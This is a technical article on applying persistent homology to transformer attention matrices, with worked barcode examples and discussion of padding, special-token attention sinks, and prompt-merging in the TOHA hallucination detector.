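# Building simplicial complexes from transformer attention matrices

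## What an attention matrix is and how it becomes a barcode

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Throughout the network, components called attention heads compute how strongly each token should draw on each of the others. For each text, a head produces an attention matrix, a square table of weights with a row and a column for every token. Persistent homology is a technique from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies how shapes are connected. It describes a shape by adding its connections one at a time and recording when separate pieces join and when holes open and close. Since 2020, researchers have applied it to attention matrices, hoping that the overall pattern of attention carries information about a text or the model that single weights do not.

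Persistent homology operates on a simplicial complex, a structure of points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, that grows in a definite order. Researchers must choose how to build this complex from the table of attention weights, and their choice can change the result.

Laida Kushnareva, Dmitri Piontkovski and Irina Piontkovskaya started the practice with a 2020 workshop submission, posted publicly in 2022. They used BERT, a Google language model built to read text rather than generate it. They treated its attention matrices as graphs, counted the connected pieces and loops, and trained a text classifier on the counts. The classifier did about as well as the conventional method on three benchmarks. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, used a wider set of such measurements to tell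 human writing from machine-written text. Perez and Reinauer (2022), in *The Topological BERT*, reproduced the workshop result and compared several ways of building the complex. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2022) used the approach to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and *HalluZig* (2026) used it to detect hallucinations, the fluent falsehoods language models produce, by following the attention graph from layer to layer.

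### The attention formula

A head starts from n vectors, one for each token. It multiplies each vector by three trained matrices and so obtains, for token i, a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The query of one token and the key of another give a score for the pair:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

Here the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, and d is the number of entries in a query. A function called softmax then turns each row of scores into a row of weights:

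w_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_in))

The head's output for token i is the weighted average of all the values, w_i1 v_1 + … + w_in v_n, so w_ij is the share of token j's value in the new representation of token i. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a single sentence yields 144 attention matrices.

Take a text of four tokens whose last token is [SEP], a marker that BERT's tokenizer adds at the end of a text. One head might produce these weights:

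| | to token 1 | to token 2 | to token 3 | to token 4 ([SEP]) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from token 1 | .10 | .60 | .20 | .10 |
| from token 2 | .15 | .10 | .50 | .25 |
| from token 3 | .05 | .30 | .10 | .55 |
| from token 4 ([SEP]) | .45 | .21 | .24 | .10 |

Every row sums to one because softmax divides each numerator by the sum of the numerators in its row. Column sums can vary. Here they are .75, 1.21, 1.04 and 1.00, and in a real head one heavily attended token can have a column sum many times larger than the rest.

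The matrix is also not symmetric. The weight from token 1 to token 2 is .60, but the weight from token 2 to token 1 is .15. This is partly because the head computes queries and keys with different matrices, so s_12, which pairs the query of token 1 with the key of token 2, can differ from s_21, which pairs the query of token 2 with the key of token 1. But the weights would usually differ even if the scores were equal, since the head divides each row by its own total. Suppose a text has three tokens and a symmetric table of scores, whose exponentials are 1 for every pair except tokens 2 and 3, where they are 8 in both directions. Row 1 then has the total 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which makes w_12 one third, while row 2 has the total 1 + 1 + 8 = 10, which makes w_21 one tenth.

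The exponential in the formula is never zero, so in a model like BERT every token gives every other token a nonzero weight. A graph with an edge for every nonzero weight would connect every pair of tokens, and would be the same for any two texts of equal length. Any informative shape must therefore come from the sizes of the weights. Kushnareva and colleagues call it problematic to keep only the edges above a single threshold, because the numbers of edges, connected pieces and loops all change with the threshold, and there is no way to tell from the matrix which threshold is correct. Persistent homology deals with this by using all the thresholds at once.

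Text-generating models also use a causal mask. Such a model learns to predict the next token from the earlier ones, so a token must not use information from later tokens. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) writes the mask as a matrix with minus infinity above the diagonal and zero elsewhere, which the head adds to the scores before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the later tokens drop out of the numerators and the denominator, and the remaining weights in each row scale up to sum to one. If the four-token head had this mask and the same scores otherwise, row 1 would become 1, 0, 0, 0, as in every causally masked matrix. Row 2 would lose its .50 and .25, and its remaining .15 and .10 would become .60 and .40. Row 3 would become .11, .67, .22 and 0, and row 4 would stay the same.

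A causal mask makes the attention matrix lower-triangular, with rows that still sum to one. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes this matrix for decoder-only transformers, the dominant design among today's large language models. BERT has no causal mask and uses context on both sides of a token. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) attributes this difference to the models' different tasks. The difference matters a good deal for building a complex, because under a causal mask one of the two weights between any two tokens is always zero. In BERT both are positive, so whoever builds the complex has to decide how to handle the pair.

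### Complexes, filtrations and barcodes

A simplex is the simplest solid shape of a given dimension. A point is a 0-simplex, an edge a 1-simplex, a filled triangle a 2-simplex and a solid tetrahedron a 3-simplex. A p-simplex has p + 1 vertices, and programs represent it as the set of those vertices. The faces of a simplex are the smaller simplices formed from some of its vertices. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that contains every face of each member, so a triangle must come with its three edges, and an edge with its two endpoints. An ordinary graph is a simplicial complex with no simplices above dimension one.

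Betti numbers count the holes in a complex. The first, b0, is the number of connected components, and the next, b1, is the number of independent loops. For an exact definition of b1, call a set of edges a cycle if every vertex touches an even number of them. Two cycles combine into a third when one keeps the edges that belong to exactly one of the two. Some cycles are the outline of a filled triangle, or of several filled triangles together, and these enclose no hole. The number b1 says how many cycles one needs to generate all the others by combination, when the outlines of filled triangles come for free. Higher Betti numbers follow the same recipe one dimension up: b2, for instance, counts hollow cavities whose walls are triangles. (Kushnareva and colleagues give the definition with integer coefficients; for the small complexes considered here the even-and-odd version leads to the same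 numbers.)

When a complex has no triangles at all, b1 follows from counting:

b1 = edges − vertices + b0

A square has 4 edges, 4 vertices and one component, so b1 = 1. Adding a diagonal gives 5 edges and b1 = 2. The figure then contains three cycles, the two triangles and the outer square, but the square does not count separately because it is the combination of the two triangles. Filling in both triangles reduces b1 to 0.

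A filtration is a nested sequence of complexes, each containing the one before. Every simplex has a filtration value, the number at which it enters, and it cannot enter before its faces. For attention, it is natural to add the strongest connections first. Because a filtration runs from low values to high ones, Kushnareva and colleagues let an edge of weight w enter at 1 − w, so an edge of weight .60 enters at .40. They also describe the process in reverse, removing ever stronger edges as a threshold rises, which gives the same graphs in the opposite order.

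As the complex grows, components merge and loops appear and fill in. Each feature has a birth value and a death value, and the interval between them is its bar. The barcode is the list of bars, grouped by dimension into H0 for components, H1 for loops and so on. Some bars never end because their features remain after the last simplex enters.

The number of bars that cover a given value is the Betti number at that value, so the barcode determines all the Betti numbers, but the Betti numbers do not always determine the barcode. If one loop fills in at exactly the value at which another opens, b1 equals 1 before and after, just as it would if a single loop had lasted the whole time. Persistent homology distinguishes these cases because it follows each loop from one complex into the next. In a bare graph, with no triangles filled in, all components are present from the start and no loop ever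 fills in, so, as Kushnareva and colleagues point out, the Betti numbers at every edge weight are enough to rebuild the barcode.

### One barcode in full

The four-token matrix has twelve weights off the diagonal, but an undirected graph on four tokens has at most six edges. Kushnareva and colleagues draw an undirected edge between two tokens if the weight in at least one direction reaches the threshold, which is the same as giving each pair the larger of its two weights. Tokens 1 and 2 get .60, tokens 3 and 4 get .55, tokens 2 and 3 get .50, tokens 1 and 4 get .45, tokens 2 and 4 get .25, and tokens 1 and 3 get .20. An edge's entry value is one minus its weight. Every triangle enters as soon as its third edge does, and every tetrahedron as soon as its last edge does. This gives the clique complex of the graph, which is what Ripser++, the software used for the 2021 paper, works with.

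| Filtration value | Edge that enters | Attention weight | What fills in | b0 | b1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (four separate tokens) | – | – | 4 | 0 |
| .40 | 1–2 | .60 | – | 3 | 0 |
| .45 | 3–4 | .55 | – | 2 | 0 |
| .50 | 2–3 | .50 | – | 1 | 0 |
| .55 | 1–4 | .45 | – | 1 | 1 |
| .75 | 2–4 | .25 | triangles 1–2–4 and 2–3–4 | 1 | 0 |
| .80 | 1–3 | .20 | triangles 1–2–3 and 1–3–4, and the tetrahedron | 1 | 0 |

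The process begins with four isolated points, each its own component. At .40 an edge joins tokens 1 and 2 into one component. At .45 an edge joins tokens 3 and 4, and at .50 the edge between tokens 2 and 3 connects the two pairs into a chain. One component dies at each of these three merges. Convention decides which of two merging components survives, but the choice does not affect the bars here because all four components were born at 0.

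The edge between tokens 1 and 4 enters at .55. The chain already connects these tokens, so no component dies, and the edge instead creates a loop, the square 1–2–3–4. The loop lasts until .75, when the edge between tokens 2 and 4 divides the square into two triangles, which fill in immediately. The last edge enters at .80 and completes the other two triangles and the tetrahedron. The four triangles alone would enclose a cavity, making b2 equal to 1, but the clique complex adds the solid tetrahedron at the same moment, so the barcode records no cavity.

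The full barcode has four H0 bars, which run from 0 to .40, 0 to .45, 0 to .50 and 0 to infinity, and one H1 bar, which runs from .55 to .75.

### Why the H0 bars come from a spanning tree

The three edges that ended a component, 1–2, 3–4 and 2–3, can also be described without topology, as the maximum spanning tree of the four-token graph. A spanning tree is a set of edges that connects all the vertices and contains no loop. On n vertices it always has n − 1 edges. The maximum spanning tree is the one with the largest total weight, which here is .60 + .55 + .50 = 1.65.

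This happens for every attention matrix because of Kruskal's algorithm, a procedure from the 1950s. In its usual form, which *Extra pearls in graph theory* (2018) states and proves, the algorithm goes through the edges from the smallest weight to the largest and keeps an edge only if it connects two parts that were still separate. The edges it keeps form a minimum spanning tree. In the filtration, edges enter in order of 1 − w, and a component dies exactly when an edge connects two parts that were still separate. The edges that end components are therefore the same ones Kruskal's algorithm keeps when the weights are 1 − w. The tree with the smallest total of 1 − w also has the largest total of w, because all spanning trees have the same number of edges.

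Keeping edges greedily produces the best tree overall, by a standard argument that *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) gives for distances and that carries over to attention with the signs reversed. We assume for now that no two weights are equal. If the tokens are divided into two groups in any way, the strongest edge between the groups must belong to the maximum spanning tree. If the tree left it out, adding it would close a loop that crosses back between the groups along a weaker edge. Removing that weaker edge would then leave a spanning tree with a larger total than the maximum, which is impossible. Whenever the filtration joins two components, the joining edge is the strongest one between the first component and all the other tokens, because a stronger edge to any of those tokens would have entered earlier and already connected that token to the component.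 Every edge that joins two components is therefore in the maximum spanning tree, and since there are n − 1 such edges, they make up the whole tree.

Ties between edge weights do not change the bars. They can produce several maximum spanning trees, but all of these have the same list of edge weights, as *TopoSteer* (2026) notes for the equivalent case of distances. A tie-breaking rule is needed only when it matters which edges are in the tree. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) fixes such a rule because it compares two neural networks by counting the edges that their trees share.

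The lengths of the finite H0 bars are thus the values 1 − w for the edges of the maximum spanning tree. Write M for the total weight of that tree. Adding up n − 1 such terms gives

sum of the finite H0 bars = (n − 1) − M

For the four tokens this is 3 − 1.65 = 1.35, which agrees with .40 + .45 + .50. Filling in the triangles makes no difference here, because it doesn't affect which points are connected.

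The identity says rather plainly what an H0 barcode measures. A short total means that a few strong links suffice to connect the text, and a long one that attention is spread thin. If all four tokens had spread their attention evenly, every weight would be .25, every finite bar would have length .75, and the sum would be 2.25 in place of 1.35. The sum also grows with the number of tokens, whatever the attention looks like. AlMarri (2026), in *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, shows that two common summaries of the finite bars, their sum and their mean, together determine the length of the text exactly:

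n = 1 + sum / mean

In the example, 1 + 1.35/.45 = 4, the token count. Giving a classifier both numbers therefore also gives it the token count, although AlMarri adds that a linear classifier cannot compute the ratio and may not be using the count.

The 2021 paper cuts each text to at most 128 tokens and gives the sum of the H0 bars as 128 − M. By the derivation above, 128 tokens have 127 finite bars, with a sum of 127 − M. The extra 1 probably comes from the bar that never ends. An infinite length can't be added to a sum, so the bar has to be cut off somewhere, and 1 is the obvious place because no weight is below zero and so no edge enters later than 1. The bar then adds exactly 1 to the sum. For the four tokens, the same cut changes the sum from 1.35 to 2.35, or 4 − 1.65.

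Kushnareva and colleagues never state that they did this, and their own illustration of a barcode leaves out the unending bar. But their list of features explicitly excludes infinite bars only for one item, the longest bar, which fits the inference. Perez and Reinauer do state that they make a similar cut for loops that never fill in, setting the death value to 1.0 for computational purposes. AlMarri omits the unending component bar. If all texts have the same number of tokens, omitting the bar instead of cutting it at 1 changes the sum of the bar lengths only by a constant, which would hardly affect a classifier. The mean is more sensitive to the choice. In the example, it is .45 with the bar omitted and about .59 with the bar cut at 1.

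### Choices that the matrix did not force

The barcode of the four tokens looks like a property of the attention matrix. It is a property of the matrix together with a series of decisions, most of which went by without comment:

- All four tokens stayed in, including [SEP], which is not part of the text. The loop runs through it.
- Each pair of weights became one number, the larger of the two. The smaller weights, such as the .15 that token 2 gives token 1, had no influence on anything.
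- The weights on the diagonal, which each token gives to itself, dropped out, and every token entered at 0 regardless of how much attention it gave or received.
- Edges entered at 1 − w, so the lengths of the bars depend on the sizes of the weights as well as on their order.
- Triangles filled in as soon as their edges were present. In the bare graph the loop born at .55 would never have ended, and two more would have joined it at .75 and .80.
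- The edges lost their direction. The larger weights around the loop all point the same way, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1, and the barcode would be the same if they did not.
- The last component kept a bar without end, which anyone who wants to compute a sum or a mean must either leave out or cut off somewhere.

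## Choosing the tokens: padding, special tokens and merged prompts

The first step in building the complex is to decide which rows and columns of the attention matrix become points. The four-token example used every row, including the one for [SEP], but a matrix taken straight from a model often has rows that are harder to justify keeping. Software adds filler tokens, called padding, to make the texts in a batch equal in length. The tokenizer adds special tokens such as [SEP] and [CLS], the marker at the start of a text in BERT. When a model answers a question, one matrix covers both the question and the answer, although a researcher may care only about the answer.

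### Padding

A model processes a batch of texts as one rectangular array, so shorter texts need padding tokens to match the length of the longest. An attention mask marks the real tokens and stops the model from attending to the padding. But the padding tokens still have rows and columns in the attention matrix, and their effect on the barcode depends on the values in those rows and columns.

Suppose first that the fillers' rows and columns contain only zeros. Each filler is then a point with no edge of positive weight. It stays separate until the filtration reaches 1, where edges of weight zero enter, so it adds one H0 bar of length 1. (If the software leaves out zero-weight edges, the bar never ends, but the usual cut at 1 gives it the same length.) Two fillers raise the sum of the H0 bars in the example from 1.35 to 3.35, although the text and its attention have not changed.

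In general, let a text have n real tokens and let fillers bring it up to N. With M again standing for the total weight of the maximum spanning tree on the real tokens,

sum of the finite H0 bars = (n − 1) − M + (N − n) = (N − 1) − M

The token count n has cancelled, but the padded sum still depends on text length through M, which is a total of n − 1 weights and so tends to grow with the text. The padded sum therefore falls as texts get longer, while the unpadded sum rises. The average weight in the example's tree is .55, so one more token with a tree edge of that weight would add .45 to the unpadded sum and subtract .55 from the padded one. Two research groups with the same texts and the same model could thus find opposite correlations between text length and the H0 sum, only because one of them left the fillers in.

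The distortion can be very large. In the data that Perez and Reinauer used, sentences from CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences, have 11 tokens on average. Padding an 11-token sentence to 128 tokens would add 117 bars of length 1 to its ten real ones. Any feature that counts long bars, such as Kushnareva and colleagues' count of bars that die above a given threshold, would then mostly count bars from padding tokens.

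The second failure is harder to notice because the fillers don't look isolated. Masks commonly apply only to columns, so they set the weight that any token gives to a filler to zero but leave the filler's own row unmasked. BERT in Hugging Face's transformers library works this way. The softmax still runs on every row, so the weights a filler gives to the real tokens sum to 1. If an edge takes the larger of the two weights between its ends, the filler joins the complex.

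We add one filler, token 5, to the four-token example and leave the other rows unchanged. Token 5 gives .48 of its attention to each of tokens 1 and 3, and .02 to each of tokens 2 and 4. At .52 the filler gets edges to tokens 1 and 3, which are already connected through token 2, so the loop 1–2–3–5 appears. It fills in at .80, when the edge between tokens 1 and 3 appears and completes the triangles 1–2–3 and 1–3–5. The barcode now has a second H1 bar, from .52 to .80, which is longer than the bar for the text's own loop (.55 to .75). Each further filler with the same row adds another such bar, so the number of loops also depends on the amount of padding.

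Deleting the fillers' rows and columns before building anything solves both problems. The deletion is harmless because the attention weights from real tokens to fillers are zero, so the real tokens' rows still sum to one.

It can be hard to find out whether a published study did this. Kushnareva and colleagues don't mention padding in their paper or in the guide to their released code, so anyone repeating the work would need to check the notebooks that compute the features. Their formula for the H0 sum, 128 − M, fits a short text with isolated padding tokens left in, but it also fits a dataset where every text reaches the 128-token limit, so it doesn't show how they handled padding.

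Padding could explain part of the paper's result on the WebText dataset, but probably not all of it. The H0 sum alone separated human from machine text with 82% accuracy, and the human texts had smaller sums. Before truncation, the human texts had an average length of 593 with a standard deviation of 177, and the machine texts 515 with a standard deviation of 322. Texts below the 128-token limit were therefore probably more common among the machine texts, and isolated padding tokens would have raised their sums, which matches the direction the paper reports. But for a rule that recognised only short machine texts to reach 82% on a balanced dataset, about 64% of the machine texts would have to be short, which is unlikely given their average length of 515.

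Padding can also enter the matrices after the model has run. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.attention_forward_pass*, part of a library for estimating how uncertain a language model is, pads the attention matrices in a batch to the size of the largest so that they fit into one array. The library does not use these matrices to compute barcodes, but anyone who did so without trimming them first would get barcodes that depended on the other texts in the batch.

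### Truncation and text length

Researchers have limited the length of texts, usually to 128 tokens, because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of tokens and the number of possible triangles grows with the cube.

Studies have enforced a token limit either by discarding long texts or by truncating them. Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya (2022), in *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need*, discarded every film review in the IMDB dataset that reached 128 tokens. This left 5,505 of 50,000 reviews, so their IMDB result covers only about the shortest ninth of the dataset. Perez and Reinauer followed the same procedure. The 2021 study of machine-written text truncated long texts instead, which avoids selecting short texts but discards most of each long one. Its news articles had an average length of 721 for human writing and 519 for machine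 writing, so 128 tokens is roughly a sixth to a quarter of an average article.

One advantage of cutting the texts is that it largely removes length as a clue to whether a human or a machine wrote them. The human and machine articles differed in length, and a classifier could have used that difference without learning anything about the writing, but after cutting, most texts fill all 128 places. Many of the Amazon reviews in the same study must have been shorter than the limit, because their average length was 179 with a standard deviation of 170. Length would have helped little with these reviews anyway, since the machine-written ones had almost the same average, 177.

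Cutting the text and cutting the matrix can also give different results. If the model reads only the first 128 tokens, every row of its attention matrix sums to one over those tokens. If BERT reads the whole text and the researcher then keeps only the top left 128 × 128 block of the matrix, the rows sum to less than one, and the remaining weights still depend on the removed tokens. With a causal mask, the first 128 rows are the same either way.

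Even with no fillers and no cutting, longer texts tend to have longer bars. As *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) explains, softmax distributes a fixed amount of attention, so the individual weights become very small as the number of tokens grows. A short calculation gives a limit. If the scores in a row differ from one another by at most D, then the largest weight in that row cannot exceed

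1 / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−D))

which is the weight of a token with the highest possible score when all the others have the lowest. For D = 4, the limit is .85 for a text of 11 tokens, .30 for 128 tokens and .10 for 512. No H0 bar can then be shorter than .15, .70 or .90 respectively. Heads that focus sharply can escape this by producing larger differences between scores, but a head with a fixed range of scores can't.

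The 2021 study found that topological features carry information about sentence length. It trained classifiers on features from single heads to sort sentences into six length groups. The best features came from the first layer, though a few heads in later layers were also useful. Barcodes of texts with different lengths are therefore hard to compare, even after careful removal of the padding tokens.

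### One well-connected token and the loops

Unlike padding, special tokens are used by the model. BERT's [CLS] token, for instance, gathers information about the whole sentence that a classifier can then use. Special tokens often become attention sinks, which receive much of the attention whatever the text is about. A sink strongly affects a clique complex, in a way that we can work out exactly.

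Suppose that at some stage of the filtration one token s has an edge to every other token. Adding s to any set of mutually connected tokens without s gives a larger set of mutually connected tokens, so the clique complex also contains the corresponding larger simplex. The complex is therefore a cone with apex s, and a cone has no holes of any dimension.

The proof for loops starts with any cycle. For each edge a–b of the cycle that avoids s, the complex contains the filled triangle s–a–b. We combine the outlines of these triangles, keeping only the edges that occur an odd number of times. Each edge a–b occurs once, so it stays. The edge s–a occurs once for each cycle edge at a that avoids s. Since a cycle has an even number of edges at every vertex, this count is odd if the cycle uses s–a, and s–a stays. Otherwise the count is even and s–a cancels. The result is the original cycle, so the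 cycle is a combination of outlines of filled triangles and encloses no hole. The same argument works for cavities, one dimension up, and in higher dimensions.

Edges never leave the filtration, so a token that has become an apex remains one, and no loop can appear later. The stage at which this happens is easy to read from the weights. For each token, find its weakest edge. The token for which this weakest edge is strongest becomes an apex first, and every H1 bar must end by then. In the example, tokens 2 and 4 both have a weakest edge of .25, the one that joins them to each other. Both become an apex when it enters at .75, and that is exactly where the loop's bar ends. (Ripser, a program for computing barcodes, uses the same fact to stop early.)

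A strong sink leaves very little room for loops. Suppose every other token gives the sink at least a share λ of its attention, and each edge takes the larger of its two weights. All edges to the sink have entered by 1 − λ, so no loop survives beyond that value. A loop also needs at least one edge that avoids the sink, because the sink's own edges form a star. Tokens that give λ to the sink have at most 1 − λ left for anything else, so an edge between two of them cannot enter before λ. Every H1 bar therefore lies between λ and 1 − λ, and its length is at most

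1 − 2λ

A sink that takes 40% of every token's attention limits loops to a length of at most 0.20, and one that takes half or more eliminates them.

In that last case, every edge to the sink is at least as strong as every edge that avoids it, so the star around the sink is a maximum spanning tree. The H0 bar lengths are then one minus the weights between the sink and each other token, which can be read off the matrix without any topology. In most such heads, those weights are the ones in the sink's column.

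The cone argument depends on filled triangles. In a graph without them, a sink destroys no loops, but its edges still enter the filtration early and affect the H0 bars.

### Dropping the special token

The simplest response is to delete the special tokens' rows and columns, as with padding. In the four-token example, this removes [SEP] and two sides of the square 1–2–3–4, so the only loop disappears. The three remaining tokens can form at most a triangle, which is filled in as soon as its third edge appears.

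But unlike a filler, [SEP] received nonzero attention. Tokens 1, 2 and 3 gave it .10, .25 and .55, so after the deletion their rows sum to .90, .75 and .45. One can leave the rows like that or divide each by its new total so that it sums to one again.

| Treatment of [SEP] | Edge 1–2 | Edge 2–3 | Edge 1–3 | Finite H0 bars | H1 bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | .60 | .50 | .20 | .40, .45, .50 | .55 to .75 |
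| dropped | .60 | .50 | .20 | .40, .50 | none |
| dropped, rows rescaled | .667 | .667 | .222 | .333, .333 | none |

Rescaling has made the two strongest edges equal. The edge between tokens 1 and 2 gets .60/.90 = .667 from row 1. The edge between tokens 2 and 3 gets .50/.75 = .667 from row 2 and the same value from row 3, where the weight was .30 before rescaling. More than half of token 3's attention had gone to [SEP], so rescaling more than doubled its remaining weights.

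The main argument against rescaling is that it can make very weak preferences look like strong links. If a token gives the sink .99 of its attention, rescaling multiplies its remaining weights by a hundred. The argument for rescaling is that without it the sink still affects the barcode after being deleted, because each token's other weights are smaller by the share the sink took. Rescaling changes the order of the edges only where tokens differ in how much attention they give the sink, as they do here. If they all gave it the same share, rescaling would multiply every edge weight by the same factor.

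Deleting [SEP] from the matrix discards some of the attention weights that BERT computed for a normal input. Deleting it from the text instead gives BERT a kind of input it was not trained on, so all the attention weights may change.

### Heads that attend to [SEP]

Kushnareva and colleagues appear to have kept the special tokens, because their worked illustration turns the sentence "I love you" into a graph with five vertices, two more than it has words. Special tokens are a tiny minority of the vertices in longer texts, but they can still receive most of the attention.

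The older view is that attention to [SEP] mostly carries no information. According to a hypothesis that Perez and Reinauer take from a 2019 study by Clark and colleagues, this attention is a "no-op", which occurs when a head's function does not apply to the current word. For example, a head that links verbs to their objects would attend to [SEP] when the current word is not a verb.

Perez and Reinauer found evidence that complicates this. The BERT heads they selected as most important to their topological classifier mostly attended to [SEP]. The classifier receives each barcode as a small image, so they scored each of the 144 heads by how strongly the classifier's output responded to changes in that head's images, averaged over the images and over many sentences. They then retrained the classifier on only the highest-scoring heads. On CoLA, with BERT fine-tuned for four rounds, accuracy was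 81.2% with all 144 heads, 81.0% with ten, 82.1% with two and 79.4% with one.

The heavy attention to [SEP] in the best heads is consistent with the view that [SEP] is a resting place. If a head rests on [SEP] when it finds nothing, the amount of attention that does not go to [SEP] indicates how much it found. For example, if a verb–object head attends mainly to [SEP] throughout a sentence, the verb may have no object, which is useful for judging grammar. The star argument shows that in a head dominated by [SEP], the H0 bars are close to a list of these amounts. On this reading, the weights on the edges to [SEP] carry information about the sentence even though the token itself carries none.

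The pruning result is limited evidence. The high-scoring heads differed between tasks, so no fixed set of [SEP] heads is useful for every task. The barcode also does not record which token is at the centre of a star, so the classifier could not have identified that token as [SEP]. A more direct test is to delete [SEP] from the matrices of the selected heads, with and without rescaling, and retrain the classifier. A large drop in accuracy would mean that the classifier had been using the edges to [SEP].

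The 2021 study provides some indirect evidence. It also computed a group of features unrelated to holes, each measuring the distance between a head's attention graph and a fixed pattern, such as every token attending to the special token [CLS], to the special token [SEP], to punctuation marks or to the previous token. These features alone detected machine text with 85.4%, 61.0% and 62.3% accuracy on the three datasets, slightly better than the barcode features, which reached 84.2%, 60.3% and 61.5%. It is therefore plausible that much of what the barcodes picked up came from simple patterns like these, though the accuracies don't show that the two groups used the same information.

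### Sinks in current models

In current text-generating models, the sink is usually the first token, often a start token that carries no meaning. *SLASH the Sink* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes sinks in models such as Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 and summarises recent explanations for them. Sinks may keep the tokens' representations from mixing too much, or they may be a by-product of how models compress information. Training experiments have also linked them to softmax, which makes every row sum to one, so a head has to put its attention somewhere.

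Liu and colleagues show a case where a sink obscures a structure whose correct form is known. They gave language models a graph written as a text list of edges, such as (0,1) (0,3) (2,3), grouped by the node each edge starts from. In some heads in the middle layers, tokens attended to earlier tokens that described edges from the same node, which produced a sawtooth pattern in the attention matrix. The pattern matched the graph, but it was faint because most of the attention went to the first token.

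Their remedy moves part of the sink's weight to the other tokens. If a token gives the sink a share λ, a factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces that share to γλ, and every other weight in the row grows by the same proportion:

new weight = old weight · (1 + (1 − γ)λ / (1 − λ))

With γ = 1 nothing changes. With γ = 0 the bracket reduces to 1/(1 − λ), which is the same as dropping the sink and rescaling the rows. Intermediate values give results between these two. If [SEP] is the sink in the four-token example and γ is .5, the edge between tokens 1 and 2 has a weight of .63 and the edge between tokens 2 and 3 has a weight of .58. These weights are closer to each other than the original ones were, but still not equal.

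When Liu and colleagues applied this inside running models, to heads they had picked for the sawtooth pattern, the models got better at answering questions about graphs and predicting properties of molecules. This is fairly good evidence that the weights outside the sink contain structure worth studying, at least in selected heads and for texts that describe graphs. Liu and colleagues warn against setting γ to 0 in a running model, because the sink seems necessary to keep the tokens' representations distinct. Deleting the sink from a saved copy of the matrix doesn't affect the model, so the only concern there is the amplified noise.

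There is a case for both versions. If the sink is kept, the barcode largely describes how much attention each token gives to the sink, which may be informative, as the [SEP] heads suggest. Dropping the sink and rescaling the rows gives a barcode that describes how the remaining attention is distributed, even if it is only a small part of the total.

### Merging the prompt into one point

Another way to reduce the influence of tokens is to merge them instead of deleting them. TOHA, a method for detecting hallucinations, keeps the prompt's tokens but treats them all as a single point. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova et al., 2025, revised 2026) introduced it for settings in which a model answers a question from a supplied text. The idea is that an answer grounded in the text should have strong links to that text.

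The method starts from an attention matrix that covers both the prompt and the response, and gives each pair of tokens a distance of one minus the attention weight. It then sets the distance between any two prompt tokens to zero and computes the H0 bars. The prompt tokens merge at distance zero, so their bars have length zero. Each remaining bar ends when a response token, or a group of them, joins another token or group. The score is the sum of the bar lengths.

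The spanning-tree identity still holds, but with a minimum spanning forest in place of the tree. Because the prompt is treated as one point, Kruskal's algorithm keeps no edges between prompt tokens. In the original graph, the edges it keeps form separate trees, each containing one prompt token, and together these trees connect every response token to the prompt at the lowest total distance. The forest has exactly one edge per response token, and no edge is longer than 1, so the score of a response with r tokens lies between 0 and r.

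In the causally masked version of the four-token matrix, the weights are .60 from token 2 to token 1; .11 and .67 from token 3 to tokens 1 and 2; and .45, .21 and .24 from token 4 to tokens 1, 2 and 3. Let tokens 1 and 2 be the prompt and tokens 3 and 4 the response. Over the whole graph, the finite H0 bars are .33, .40 and .55, which sum to 1.28. When the prompt tokens are merged, token 3 joins the prompt at .33 and token 4 at .55, so the score is .88, without the .40 for the link between the two prompt tokens.

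The score is useful in only some of a model's heads. Bazarova and colleagues use a small set of labeled responses to find heads where hallucinated responses score higher than grounded ones, then average the scores from the best heads to judge new responses. The method needs labels to choose the heads, but it doesn't train a classifier. They had found that the older approach, a classifier trained on general features of the attention graph, was not accurate enough for this task.

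Merging the prompt makes sense because of the causal mask. Prompt tokens cannot attend to the response, so the weights among them are the same whatever the model answers and can't help distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same question. Yet these weights can dominate an ordinary barcode. With a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 20, the full graph has 519 finite bars, and merging the prompt leaves only 20 of nonzero length.

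Bazarova and colleagues tested the effect of merging the prompt by comparing their score with the score from the full spanning tree, which includes the prompt. They report ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen grounded one, so .50 is no better than guessing. On CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about short passages, merging the prompt raised ROC AUC from .75 to .90 for one model and from .60 to .89 for another. On MS MARCO, a dataset of search engine questions, it rose from below .40 to .65 or more.

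The paper swaps the merged-prompt scores of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B between its main results and its ablation, on both datasets. This looks like a labelling error in one of the two places. It changes the size of each model's gain but not the conclusion, because on each dataset both merged-prompt scores are higher than both full-tree scores.

On MS MARCO, the full tree scored below .40, which is worse than guessing, and reversing its predictions would give more than .60. So the full tree did contain some information about hallucination, but the detector used it in the wrong direction. One possible cause is the length and content of the prompts, which affect the full tree and may happen to correlate with easier questions. If so, merging helps partly by removing a misleading signal, and the gain from .40 to .65 exaggerates how much more information the forest contains about an answer.

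Merging also has a weakness. A response token can join the forest through another response token, so most of the answer need not be close to the prompt. For example, in an answer of 20 tokens, the first might be linked to the prompt with a weight of .60, and each later token to the one before it with the same weight. Each link adds 1 − .60 = .40 to the score, for a total of 8.0. If the link to the prompt were only .10, the score would rise only to 8.5, even though the whole answer would depend on that one weak link.

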